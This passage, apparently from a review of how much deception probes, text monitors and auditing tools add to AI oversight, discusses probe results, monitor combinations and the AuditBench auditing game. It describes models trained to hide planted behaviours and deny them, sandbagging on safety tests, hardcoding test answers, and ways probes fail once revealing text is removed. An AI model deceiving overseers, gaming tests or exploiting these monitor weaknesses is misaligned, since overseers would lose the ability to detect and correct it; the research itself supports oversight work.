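Guo and colleagues define theoretic value as the value of the input alone, so it should be zero for this task. They report a positive figure because their algorithm, which groups similar cases to prevent overfitting, sorts cases by explanation and output before input text. Each "input" group therefore also reveals the explanation and the output, and the ceiling they report is for all three together. That ceiling is useful for an audit, but because the algorithm assumes the explanation adds nothing to the text, it can't be used to test that assumption.

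Another weakness of the audit as a guide to real oversight is that it has only one model in each state. Any difference between the two, even an accidental one from training, therefore identifies the toxic model. The same features might not work on a third model. To find out, researchers would need several models in each state and would have to test the features on held-out models.

The instructions also differed, since only the prompt with features gave Qwen3-14B the role of a security analyst. The gains over the baseline might therefore partly reflect the wording, although this can't explain why accuracy rose between one feature and five. Hullman says studies must tell their participants the prior and the scoring rule, but neither prompt stated either one.

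### Explanations and human decisions

Guo and colleagues also reanalysed two experiments with people. In one, by Lai and Tan, participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. In the other, by Bansal and colleagues, they judged whether book and beer reviews were positive. In both experiments the state is a fact about the input, so the original argument applies and explanations could help only because people aren't ideal reasoners.

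| Task | Explanation | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive hotel reviews | Heatmap of influential words | 0.10 |
| | Two similar reviews | 0.08 |
| | Heatmap of random words | 0.07 |
| Sentiment of book reviews | Four kinds | 0.00 to 0.01 |
| Sentiment of beer reviews | Four kinds | −0.02 to 0.00 |

Participants were poor at spotting fake reviews without help. An ideal reasoner who saw only their unaided verdicts would have gained about 0.1 over the prior, about a fifth of the theoretic value. All three explanations helped.

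Highlighting words at random adds no evidence about whether a review is fake, but it raised accuracy by 0.07 (confidence interval 0.03 to 0.10), compared with 0.10 (0.07 to 0.13) for the real heatmap. The intervals overlap, so much of the benefit may have come from something other than the choice of words, such as closer reading. If the real heatmap had been compared only with no heatmap, the whole 0.10 gain would have been attributed to the explanation's content. Tests of whether interpretability tools help people need a similar control, such as a list of random SAE features.

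For sentiment, some explanations had substantial independent value. One kind of explanation for book reviews gave an ideal reasoner about half of the theoretic value. But participants' unaided decisions already reflected nearly all the information in the explanations, so their human-complementary value was close to zero. Guo and colleagues say that this near-zero value would have predicted the disappointing result. They recommend testing people without explanations first, then choosing explanations that supply the information those people miss.

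A much larger body of evidence comes from Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. Guo and colleagues describe this meta-analysis as covering 370 studies, but 370 is the number of effect sizes, which came from 106 experiments in 74 papers. Each experiment compared people alone, an AI alone and the two together. The results are in standard deviations:

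| Comparison | Average difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |

People performed better with AI help than without it, but on average people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Adding explanations did not significantly change either result.

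The result depended on who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. They cite an experiment in which people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73% and the two together with 69%. With images of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. An overseer who can't tell a deceptive transcript from an honest one is probably more like the people judging hotel reviews.

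*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same studies and found a possible reason why explanations made so little difference. Most of the experiments gave participants no feedback on whether their answers were right, so they had little chance to learn when the AI or its explanations were reliable. When participants had both explanations and feedback, the human and AI together beat the better of the two alone by 0.30, but with explanations and no feedback they fell short of it by 0.31.

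This fits Guo and colleagues' point that users who know nothing about an explanation's reliability can't benefit from it, but the evidence is weak. Only 24 effect sizes come from conditions with both explanations and feedback, and the credible interval for the 0.30 estimate runs from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the experiments varied only the feedback, so other differences between the studies might explain the gap. If feedback is the cause, overseers have a problem, because they seldom learn whether a real model was deceptive. They could still practise on test models with planted behaviours, where the researchers know the answers.

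### When a more informative tool leads to worse decisions

People who misjudge what a reading means may act on it and do worse than they would have without it. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, studies users who distort probabilities consistently, so that the probability they reach depends only on the one Bayes' rule would give. Whitmeyer proves that, of these updating methods, only Bayes' rule guarantees that moving to a tool higher in the Blackwell order never lowers the user's expected payoff and raises it in at least one decision problem. Whitmeyer calculates these payoffs with the correct probabilities, even though the user acts on distorted ones.

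Overreaction can make a tool worse than nothing. At a 40% prior, the probability of deception is still about 13% when Tool A raises no alarm, so an ideal overseer ignores the tool and holds every model, for an expected loss of 6. An overseer who exaggerates every change in probability by a fifth believes the probability has fallen to 7.5%, which is below the 9.1% threshold, and deploys the model. The expected loss rises to 8.6, so Tool A has a value of −2.6 for this overseer. Whitmeyer notes that in some decisions an overreacting user's losses have no limit.

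Underreaction is safer than overreaction. Whitmeyer credits Morris and Shin (1997) and Braghieri (2023) with showing that users who underreact to a tool never do worse with it than without it. At worst, they stick with the action they would have taken anyway. But they can do worse with a more informative tool than with a less informative one.

Suppose a new version of Tool A divides the absence of an alarm into two readings, "faint signal" and "silence". It ranks above the original, because anyone can merge the two readings again. Take an overseer with a 10% prior who moves only a fifth of the way towards the correct probability:

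| Reading | If the model is deceptive | If the model is safe | Correct probability of deception | Underreacting overseer's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 80% | 10% | 47% | 17% |
| Faint signal | 15% | 25% | 6.25% | 9.25% |
| Silence | 5% | 65% | 0.8% | 8.2% |

With the original tool, the overseer's estimate after no alarm is 8.5%. This is below the threshold, so the overseer correctly deploys the model and gets Tool A's full value of 6.1. With the new version, the estimate after a faint signal is 9.25%, just above the threshold, so the overseer holds the model even though deploying it would be better. In 1,000 models, this holds back 225 more safe ones, which loses 2,250, and catches 15 more deceptive ones, which saves 1,500. The new version is therefore worth only 5.35 to this overseer, even though it is more informative. An ideal overseer would still get 6.1 from it, and would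 gain another 0.54 if the infallible audit were available at a loss of 4 per model audited.

The theorem shows only that every distortion of this kind has such a case, not that better tools will usually hurt people. It also has exceptions. If there are two states, a more informative tool never hurts users who update correctly but keep their beliefs within certain limits, such as an overseer who treats every probability below 3% as 3%. These users gain nothing from a tool that improves only on readings already beyond the limits. With three or more states, the only continuous rules under which a better tool never hurts are Bayes' rule and sticking to one belief whatever the evidence. Whitmeyer also constructs rules that satisfy both conditions by making the distortion depend on the tool as a whole.

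Software could prevent the mistake in the example by applying Bayes' rule and showing the overseer only "hold" or "deploy". This display is a garbling of the new tool's readings, but it is worth 6.1 to the underreacting overseer, compared with 5.35 for the full readings. The software needs the right prior and losses, and the overseer has to follow its advice.

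## How much does a deception detector add to reading the text?

Tool A is worth 6.1 to an overseer with no other evidence. But most overseers can already read the model's replies, and many have other tools. They need to know a new tool's *added value*, which is the value of all their evidence with the tool minus its value without the tool. If $X$ is the evidence they have and $Y$ is the new tool's output, the added value is

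$$V(Y \mid X) = V(X,Y) - V(X)$$

The value a tool adds to reading the text, like any value of information, is never negative for an ideal overseer. It can be zero even when the tool is valuable on its own, and a tool that is worthless on its own can still add a lot.

Two signals are *substitutes* in a decision if having one makes the other worth less, and *complements* if having one makes the other worth more. Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, give the example of a commuter deciding whether to take an umbrella. A barometer reading and a look at the clouds are substitutes. Temperature and dew point are complements, because neither predicts rain well alone, but rain is likely when the two are close.

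### Tools A and B together

Suppose the overseer runs both tools on every model, and their errors are independent once the state is fixed. At the 10% prior, 1,000 models divide up as follows:

| Readings | Deceptive models | Safe models | Probability of deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both raise an alarm | 76 | 36 | 68% |
| Only Tool A | 4 | 54 | 6.9% |
| Only Tool B | 19 | 324 | 5.5% |
| Neither | 1 | 486 | 0.2% |

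With a loss of 100 for each miss, the decision threshold is 9.1%, so the overseer holds a model only if both tools raise an alarm. The expected loss is 0.036 × 10 + 0.024 × 100 = 2.76, which makes the pair worth 6.24. Tool B is worth 4.9 alone but adds only 0.14 to Tool A, because it changes the decision only for the 58 models that Tool A flags and Tool B doesn't. The overseer now releases them, which avoids a loss of 540 on the 54 safe models but adds a loss of 400 on the four deceptive ones.

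If a miss incurs a loss of 1,000, the threshold falls to about 1%, and the overseer deploys a model only if neither tool raises an alarm. The expected loss is 0.414 × 10 + 0.001 × 1,000 = 5.14, compared with 9 for holding every model. Together the tools are worth 3.86, although Tool A is worth 0 alone and Tool B 0.4.

| Miss cost | Tool A | Tool B | Both tools | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
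| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | Complements |
| 50 | 3.1 | 1.15 | 3.44 | Substitutes |
| 100 | 6.1 | 4.9 | 6.24 | Substitutes |
| 150 | 5.1 | 4.65 | 5.1 | Substitutes |
| 300 | 2.1 | 3.9 | 4.56 | Substitutes |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.4 | 3.86 | Complements |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0 | 2.86 | Complements |

The tools are substitutes when the miss cost is between about 42 and 360. At a miss cost of 150, Tool B adds nothing to Tool A, even though their errors are independent, because no reading from Tool B is strong enough to change the decision based on Tool A's reading.

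In *All Substitution Is Local*, Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) prove that one signal can reduce the value of another only if the first could change the decision on its own. This is because, if Tool A is worth 0 alone, the tools' separate values add up to Tool B's value, and having both tools can't be worth less than having Tool B.

That explains why the tools aren't substitutes at a miss cost of 1,000, but not why the pair is worth so much more than Tool B. If the overseer uses only Tool B and it raises no alarm, the probability of deception falls to 0.92%, barely below the 0.99% threshold, so the overseer gains little by deploying. If Tool A also raises no alarm, the probability falls to 0.2%, and deploying is clearly better.

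Two signals may be complements even if each can change the decision alone. In an example from Shah and colleagues with three states and three actions, one signal helps to identify the first state and the other helps to identify the second. Either signal can change the decision alone, but seeing the first makes the second 2.25 times as valuable because they bear on different choices.

Tools that detect different flaws also tend to overlap less. The sycophancy detector and the goal detector described earlier are each worth 3.2 to an overseer who wants to hold models with either flaw. If their errors are independent, the two together are worth 5.76. They are substitutes, but each adds 2.56 for an overseer who already has the other, or 80% of its value alone.

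The value of a pair depends heavily on how independent the tools' errors are. Suppose instead that Tool B raises an alarm on every model that Tool A flags, with the same alarm rates as before. The pair is then worth 6.1 at a miss cost of 100 and 0.4 at a miss cost of 1,000, the same as the better tool alone. An overseer can't tell from the two likelihood tables which case applies. Someone has to run both tools on the same models and count how often they are both wrong.

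Complements also make it harder to choose a set of tools on a budget. Chen and Waggoner show that if the signals are substitutes, efficient methods can find a set within budget worth at least 63% as much as the best one, but if they are complements, no efficient method can guarantee any positive share. For example, at a miss cost of 2,000, an overseer who tested tools one at a time and discarded those that were worthless on their own would discard both Tool A and Tool B.

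### Measuring what people miss

An overseer's existing evidence often includes someone's judgment. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proposes two measures of what a signal adds to a person's or an AI's decisions. It appeared at ICLR 2026 as *The Value of Information in Human-AI Decision-Making*.

Their *agent-complementary information value* (ACIV) is the value a signal adds for an ideal reasoner who already has those decisions, much like the human-complementary value described earlier. The *instance-level* version (ILIV) is the expected gain in cases where the signal has a particular reading.

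For an overseer who already follows Tool A's verdicts, Tool B has an ACIV of 0.14 at a miss cost of 100. An alarm from Tool B has an ILIV of 0, because it never changes what the overseer should do. Tool B raises no alarm 54.5% of the time, and the ILIV is then about 0.26, which gives the average of 0.14.

To estimate ACIV from data, researchers train one algorithm to predict the state from the decisions alone and another to predict it from the decisions and the signal. They choose the best action for each prediction and compare the average payoffs. Both algorithms must be well calibrated and tested on data they weren't trained on, since overfitting could make a useless signal look valuable.

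Guo, Wu and colleagues tested these measures in a preregistered experiment with 421 people in the United States. Each participant guessed the prices of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, from six features, then revised the guesses after seeing an AI's predictions. The researchers renamed two of the features "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and rescaled their values so that participants could make little use of them.

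One AI used all six features, with noise added to lower its accuracy. The other used only the four that people could understand. Their average errors were nearly equal (14.3% and 14.5% of the price), but the first could add more to people's guesses, with an ACIV of 6.5 × 10⁸ in squared error, compared with 3.7 × 10⁸ for the second.

One group of participants saw only the prediction. A second group also saw SHAP values, a standard way to divide a prediction among the input features. A third group saw SHAP values with highlights on the features that supplied the most complementary information. The researchers calculated the highlights by applying the SHAP method to ILIV instead of the prediction, using guesses from an earlier group of people.

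| Display | Reduction in error with the six-feature AI, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 5.96 | 5.50 to 6.42 |
| SHAP values | 5.88 | 5.47 to 6.28 |
| SHAP values and highlights | 6.94 | 6.50 to 7.38 |

Across all three displays, the six-feature AI reduced people's errors by 6.24 points and the four-feature AI by 5.96. ACIV predicted this order, but the difference is small and seems to come entirely from the highlights. With highlights, the four-feature AI reduced errors by only 5.31 points. If the three groups had equal weight in the average, it must have reduced them by about 6.3 points in the other two, slightly more than the six-feature AI did. People apparently benefited from the extra information only when the display showed them where it was.

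The experiment doesn't test oversight, and the researchers built the complementary information into it by disguising two features. But a reanalysis of earlier data on deepfake videos also found people underusing a good signal. An AI's predictions contained about 65% of the total possible information value, and people's unaided judgments contained about 15%. When people saw the AI's predictions before judging, their judgments contained only about 30%.

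### What probes add to a text monitor

An overseer checking for deception would naturally start with the text, either by having a person read it or by giving it to a *black-box monitor*, usually a language model that judges another model's outputs. The overseer can't tell from a probe's detection rate alone how much the probe adds to such a monitor.

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) reported some of the best-known detection rates in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, using either simple roleplaying scenarios or contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive. They then tested the probes in more realistic settings, such as when the model concealed insider trading or *sandbagged* (deliberately did badly on a safety test). The AUROCs were between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat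 responses, the probe caught 95–99% of deceptive responses.

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) later reproduced the probe, which caught 86.7% at the same kind of threshold on a roleplaying test set, and describes this as matching the original results. The headline range therefore doesn't seem to cover every test. The 1% rate was also measured on chat unrelated to deception, so honest answers in a tense insider-trading scenario might set off more false alarms. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues considered the probes promising but not good enough to be a robust defence.

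In *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts*, Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim compared monitors with and without access to these probes' scores. They call the difference in performance the black-to-white boost. It is similar to added value, but it measures how much a real monitor gains from the scores instead of how much an ideal reasoner would.

The black-box monitor was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which read and reasoned about the response. One white-box monitor was the same model with the probe's scores in its prompt. Another method combined the model's own rating with the probe's average score, and five others used the probe alone in different ways. The test sets included roleplaying scenarios, insider trading, sandbagging and code with hidden backdoors.

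Parrack and colleagues found "weak but encouraging" boosts. According to the *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* poster, the best method was to average the probe's score over the whole response. Across the five datasets, this method had an average AUROC of 0.94 and caught 97% of deceptive responses with a 1% false positive rate on control data. Claude usually did better with the probe's scores than without them, but it did worse with them on the backdoored code. Extra information could not have worsened an ideal reasoner's results, so Claude must have given the scores too much weight there or misread them.

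Probes and text monitors have both improved since then. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained larger probes on 163,016 transcripts and tested them on AI agents that were secretly pursuing a side task. After each action an agent took, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "No" and "Yes".

| Test environment | AUROC of the best probe | AUROC of the best text monitor |
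|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena | 0.987 | 0.977 |
| BashArena | 0.980 | 0.976 |

The text monitors might have done better if they had seen the agents' written reasoning as well as their actions. On BashArena, the researchers had to ask specifically about a hidden side task, because vaguer questions caused false alarms in long transcripts. An overseer who doesn't know what kind of misbehaviour to expect might not choose such a good question.

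These results compare the probe alone with the text monitor alone, so they don't show how well the two would work together, which depends on how much their errors overlap. Even if either could largely replace the other, the probe may still be the better choice because the text monitors cost orders of magnitude more to run.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, come closer to measuring added value by giving a lie detector increasing access to four language models. The detector first received only the reply text, then also the probabilities the model gave to words, then the hidden layers one at a time, starting nearest the output. The first hidden layer made a crucial difference, and further layers added little. The detector had at most 30,000 parameters, so a capable language model reading the same text might have closed some of the gap between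 text and hidden-layer access.

When Goyal and colleagues tested the detector on types of lies that were not in its training data, it sometimes did worse with more access. More access can't make an ideal reasoner worse, but a trained detector can learn activation patterns specific to the lies it has seen, and these may mislead it about new ones.

One response is to train a separate probe for each type of deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* finds that a single universal probe gained only 0.032 in AUROC, while matching probes to types of deception could have gained 0.108. But the 0.108 comes from choosing the best probe for each type after seeing the results, which an overseer can't do. The overseer could run all the probes at once, but five probes that each have a 1% false positive rate and err independently would together flag almost 5% of honest responses.

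### Lies that leave no trace in the text

A probe adds most when the text contains no evidence of deception, as with the two models whose denials were identical. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (FAR.AI Deception Team, 2026) recommends using both probes and text monitors, because probes take so little compute to run.

Hollinsworth and colleagues distinguish between contextual and introspective falsehoods. A *contextual* falsehood contradicts something earlier in the transcript, such as the result of a calculation, so a careful reader can detect it. Recognising an *introspective* falsehood, such as the lie among the identical denials, requires further knowledge about the model.

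Suppose 80 of 100 lies are contextual and 20 are introspective, and a text monitor catches all the contextual lies and none of the introspective ones. One probe catches 76 contextual lies and no introspective ones. A second probe catches 60 contextual lies and 16 introspective ones. Both probes detect 76% of the lies and could have the same false positive rate, but only the second catches lies that the text monitor misses, adding 16 to the total.

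There is evidence that many probes, like the one that adds no catches, detect little that a reader of the text would miss. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested probes for sandbagging, sycophancy and bias. Removing the text that gave the behaviour away, such as system prompts and written reasoning, lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

They also trained test models that showed the behaviour without mentioning it. For sandbagging, the AUROC was 0.51 on these models, compared with 0.89 in the unfiltered tests. For bias, it was 0.58, compared with 0.74. An AUROC of 0.51 is almost no better than chance, so the sandbagging probe would have added almost nothing in the cases where a reader most needed help.

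Probes for malicious intent in prompts can fail even more severely. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that their AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 when the researchers removed the most revealing words. The probes then usually scored harmless prompts higher than malicious ones, so an overseer who trusted the scores would have done worse than one who ignored them.

Later results on hidden goals conflict. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving compared two probes, including one based on Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method, with a classifier that used word probabilities and a monitor that read the model's reasoning. According to Hollinsworth and colleagues, these probes were ineffective on models with a hidden goal, but their own probes were highly effective in the same setting, with AUROCs of up to 0.997.

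The difference may be due to the larger training set and to a more complex probe that combines six layers and many tokens. If so, the earlier failures reflect the limits of simple probes rather than a lack of information in the activations. But these results come from test models, and it is not always clear that such models believe the opposite of what they say. An overseer should see results for cases where the text contains no sign of deception before relying on a probe to add to a text monitor.

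### When one response in 10,000 is deceptive

A probe's alarms may not be worth acting on if deception is rare, even if the probe catches 95% of deceptive responses and flags only 1% of honest ones. Suppose one response in 10,000 is deceptive. Out of a million responses, 100 are deceptive and 999,900 are honest. The probe flags 95 of the deceptive ones and 9,999 of the honest ones, so only 0.94% of its alarms are correct.

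Let $H$ be the harm from a deceptive response that passes, and $c$ the cost of reviewing one flagged response. If reviewers always recognise a lie and prevent the harm, flagging is worthwhile when $95H > 10{,}094c$, or when a review costs less than about 1/106 of $H$. At $5 per review, a missed lie would have to do more than $531 of harm for flagging to be worthwhile.

This is the usual comparison of the probability of deception after an alarm with the decision threshold, which here is $c/H$. For the same probe at different base rates, it gives:

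| Share of responses that are deceptive | Correct alarms per million responses | False alarms per million responses | Highest review cost worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% of the harm |
| 1 in 1,000 | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% of the harm |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.94% of the harm |

When deception is this rare, reducing false alarms helps much more than catching the last few lies. At one in 10,000, raising the detection rate from 95% to 100% increases the highest acceptable review cost only from 0.94% to 0.99% of the harm. Reducing the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% instead increases it to 8.7%.

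Combining the probe with a text monitor can reduce false alarms. Suppose the text monitor has the same error rates as the probe, their errors are independent, and the overseer reviews only responses that both flag. Out of a million responses, the overseer would then review about 90 deceptive ones and 100 honest ones. A review is now worth paying for if it costs up to 47% of the harm that catching a deceptive response would prevent.

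Suppose a review costs $5 and a missed lie does $500 of harm. Reviewing every response that one detector flags would prevent $47,500 of harm per million responses but cost $50,470, so a single detector is worth nothing and the overseer should ignore its alarms. Reviewing only the responses that both detectors flag prevents about $45,100 of harm and costs about $950, for a net value of about $44,200 before the cost of running the detectors. The overseer can also save most of the text monitor's running cost by using it only on the roughly 1% of responses that the probe flags.

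Overlapping errors reduce this benefit. If the probe also flags a tenth of the text monitor's false alarms, the number of honest responses sent to reviewers rises from 100 to 1,000, and the highest justifiable review cost falls from 47% to 8.3% of the harm. A probe that responds to the same words as the text monitor could share nearly all of the monitor's false alarms, making the pair little better than either detector alone. Researchers can measure the overlap by running the probe on honest responses that the text monitor wrongly flagged and counting how many the probe also flags.

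## Which tools help auditors find hidden behaviours?

A deception probe checks whether a single response is deceptive, but an auditor has to work out what is wrong with a model, usually without a list of possible flaws. Researchers test auditing tools with *auditing games*, in which one group trains a model to have a hidden flaw and another group tries to find it without being told what it is. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and co-authors ran such a game with four human teams, three of which found the flaw. Four teams are too few to compare tools, and a team that has learned the answer can't repeat the game.

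Language models can repeat an audit as often as researchers like. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used one as an automated investigator to compare 13 sets of tools on 56 test models.

### The test models and the investigator

The main test models are all versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct that play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, and each has one of 14 planted behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations. Others appear only in certain contexts. For example, one makes a model favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another makes it give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally.

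Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. In *transcript distillation*, they trained the model on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. In *synthetic document fine-tuning*, they trained it on 40,000 invented documents describing PRISM-4 as having the behaviour.

Many of these models admitted the behaviour when asked, which a competent deceiver wouldn't do, so a second round of training taught them not to confess. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trained them to imitate replies that revealed nothing. A stronger method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), also penalised example confessions. Two ways of planting the behaviour and two ways of hiding it make four training recipes for each of the 14 behaviours.

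The KTO models also learned to invent replies from the user, which nobody intended. This happened because, on average, about 11% of their training pairs rewarded them for writing the user's next message. Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated every experiment. In the worst-affected model, the share of responses with invented replies fell from 66.3% to 0.6%. The corrected results differ somewhat from those the team published in a March 2026 blog post.

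The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. It can always chat with the target model and change the target's standing instructions, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it has one more tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submits ten predictions, and another language model judges whether any matches the planted behaviour. Each configuration had 896 runs, 16 on each target model.

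### What each tool achieved

| Tool added to chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box. In text completion, the target continues raw text outside any conversation. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message instead of the assistant's. In prefilling, the investigator writes the first few words of the target's reply, and the target continues from there.

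None of these helped when the investigator had to write every prompt itself. The scaffolded versions use another language model to write up to 100 varied prompts, run the target on all of them and return the results together. Some of the improvement may come from collecting more responses. The 25,000-token limit covers only the investigator's writing, so the success rates don't reflect the extra computation. An overseer should subtract the cost of that computation before comparing the tools, as with Tools A and B.

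Honesty steering changes the target's activations by adding a pattern that distinguishes honest answers from dishonest ones. The investigator sees the steered reply next to the normal one. An ideal investigator could ignore the steered reply, so the 13-point fall reflects how Claude Haiku 4.5 used the tool.

Black-box tools don't always work best. Sheshadri and colleagues mention another auditing game in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that were deliberately underperforming on tests.

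### How the results change with the training recipe

AuditBench includes five white-box tools: SAEs, activation oracles, honesty steering, a second kind of steering based on prefilled confessions, and the logit lens, which shows what words the model would predict from its activations partway through its calculation. Their average effect depended on how the target was trained:

| How the behaviour was planted | Training against confession | Change in success rate with a white-box tool |
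|---|---|---|
| Documents | SFT | From 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Transcripts | SFT | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | KTO | Down 3.5 points |
| Transcripts | KTO | Down 3.8 points |

The four groups are the same size, so these changes almost cancel out. But the averages include honesty steering, which did badly enough to hide some of what the other tools achieved. On the document-trained SFT models, it was 11 points worse than chat alone, so the other four white-box tools must have averaged about 11 points better than chat. Over all 56 models, those four were about 3 points better than chat.

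Honesty steering may also explain most of the decline on the KTO models. If it was about equally harmful in the three groups for which the text doesn't give its separate result, the other four tools lowered success on the KTO models by only about a point. They would be of little use on those models, but not very harmful.

The tools' settings may have contributed too. Sheshadri and colleagues chose them using 12 of the 56 models, all 12 trained with SFT, so the settings might not suit the KTO models.

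Scaffolded text completion depends even more on the training recipe. It found the behaviour in 86.6% of runs on document-trained SFT models and 82.6% on document-trained KTO models. Its overall rate was 58.0%, so it must have succeeded in only about 31% of runs on transcript-trained models. This makes sense because a model that learned about its flaw from documents is likely to reveal it when asked to continue one.

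An overseer auditing a real model won't know which training recipe, if any, produces flaws like the model's. If only one real flaw in five resembled those planted with documents, the expected success rate of scaffolded text completion would be about 42% instead of 58%. The results for the hardest group, transcript-trained KTO models, may be the most sobering. Nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone on these models, and the best improved on it by only 2.1 points.

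Even that group may be easier to audit than models whose flaws weren't planted. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training on a planted behaviour changes a small, readable part of a model's activations, while a flaw that emerges in ordinary training might be more diffuse.

### How the results change with the behaviour

Petri is an automated tester that turns short scenario descriptions into long conversations with the target. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it about 318 times on each model and gave the investigator the 50 most concerning or bizarre transcripts, with summaries. Petri was worse than chat alone overall, but not for every behaviour:

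| Planted behaviour | Found with Petri | Found with chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Defer-To-Users: agrees with users who are wrong | 41 of 64 runs | 17 of 64 runs |
| Animal Welfare: withholds information that might be used to harm animals | 37 of 64 runs | 60 of 64 runs |

Suppose an overseer cares about only these two behaviours. The weight on each should be the probability that a model has it multiplied by the loss that finding it would avoid. If $w$ is the share of the total weight on Defer-To-Users, Petri is the better choice when

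$$41w + 37(1-w) > 17w + 60(1-w) \quad\Rightarrow\quad w > \frac{23}{47} \approx 0.49$$

With equal weights, the two are almost tied, at 78 successes for Petri and 77 for chat. A modest change in the weights is enough to make one clearly better:

| Weight on Defer-To-Users | Weighted success with Petri | Weighted success with chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 59% | 77% |
| 50% | 61% | 60% |
| 75% | 62.5% | 43% |

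A company that sells a medical chatbot might worry most that its model will agree with mistaken users, in which case it should choose Petri. A company worried that a model will withhold information because of its own values should choose chat. The break-even point is uncertain because results vary by chance between runs. If the runs are independent, its 95% interval is about 35% to 63%, so an overseer whose weights fall in that range has little reason to prefer either tool.

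The results also depend on Petri's setup. Its default scenarios mostly give the target an opportunity for serious sabotage and were not designed to cover these 14 behaviours, so other scenarios might change which behaviours it finds.

Some behaviours were very hard to find without the right tool. The investigator rarely discovered the target's special treatment of Anthropic researchers by chatting, and no white-box tool helped. With scaffolded user sampling, the investigator succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained SFT model and 14 of 16 on the transcript-trained one. When the target had to write users' messages, it invented users who worked at Anthropic, which led the investigator to compare how the target treated people from different companies.

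SAEs had their clearest success with a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. On the document-trained SFT version, chat alone found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs, and adding SAEs raised this to 8. The features related to AI governance and criticism of government, so the investigator asked about AI policy. But activation oracles succeeded in 14 runs, and scaffolded prefilling and text completion in 15 each. This was also one of the 12 models that Sheshadri and colleagues used to choose the SAE tool's settings, so the SAE result may overstate how well the tool works.

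### Why investigators miss evidence

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool's output without the investigator. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 made ten predictions from a single prompt containing the output. In another, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told the planted behaviour and judged whether each piece of output was strong evidence for it. Tools that did well on these tests often failed to help the investigator, which the paper calls the *tool-to-agent gap*. This is similar to the gap between theoretic and behavioural value, although neither test measures what an ideal reasoner could gain.

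The second test probably overstates the evidence, because the judge already has the answer. It also doesn't measure how often the same output would come from a model without the behaviour.

One cause of the gap is that the investigator underused its tools. It never used text completion in two thirds of the runs where that tool was available. On the document-trained behaviours that scaffolded text completion reliably revealed, the investigator succeeded in only about 15% of runs with the unscaffolded version. When it had prefilling, it often started the target's response with words the target would probably have used anyway. Scaffolding helps because the investigator no longer has to think of good inputs or call the tool repeatedly.

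Noise was another cause. Investigators that read Petri's summaries questioned the target roughly a third as often as those with chat alone. Half of them used those questions to test ideas from Petri, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself, which almost never came up in the chat-only runs. Honesty steering often made targets admit to flaws they didn't have, and investigators then wasted time on those flaws. Reporting a tool's false alarm rate alongside its findings might reduce this problem, but only if investigators take the rate into account.

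The investigator also struggled to turn evidence into the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers directly into its code. SAEs showed features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator asked general coding questions and never tested for this kind of cheating. Another model became more and more peppy as a conversation continued. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the investigator mistook it for sycophancy.

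These causes need different remedies. A more informative tool would do little for an investigator that doesn't use the tools it has, and scaffolding can't supply a hypothesis the investigator doesn't think of. A stronger model might be better at both using tools and thinking of hypotheses, so the ranking could change with the investigator even if the tools and targets stay the same.

### When a success rate measures value

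Let $P(b)$ be the probability that a model has behaviour $b$, $g(b)$ the loss avoided by finding it, and $s_T(b)$ the chance of finding it with tool $T$. If wrong predictions carry no penalty, the expected gain from an audit is

$$\sum_b P(b)\, g(b)\, s_T(b)$$

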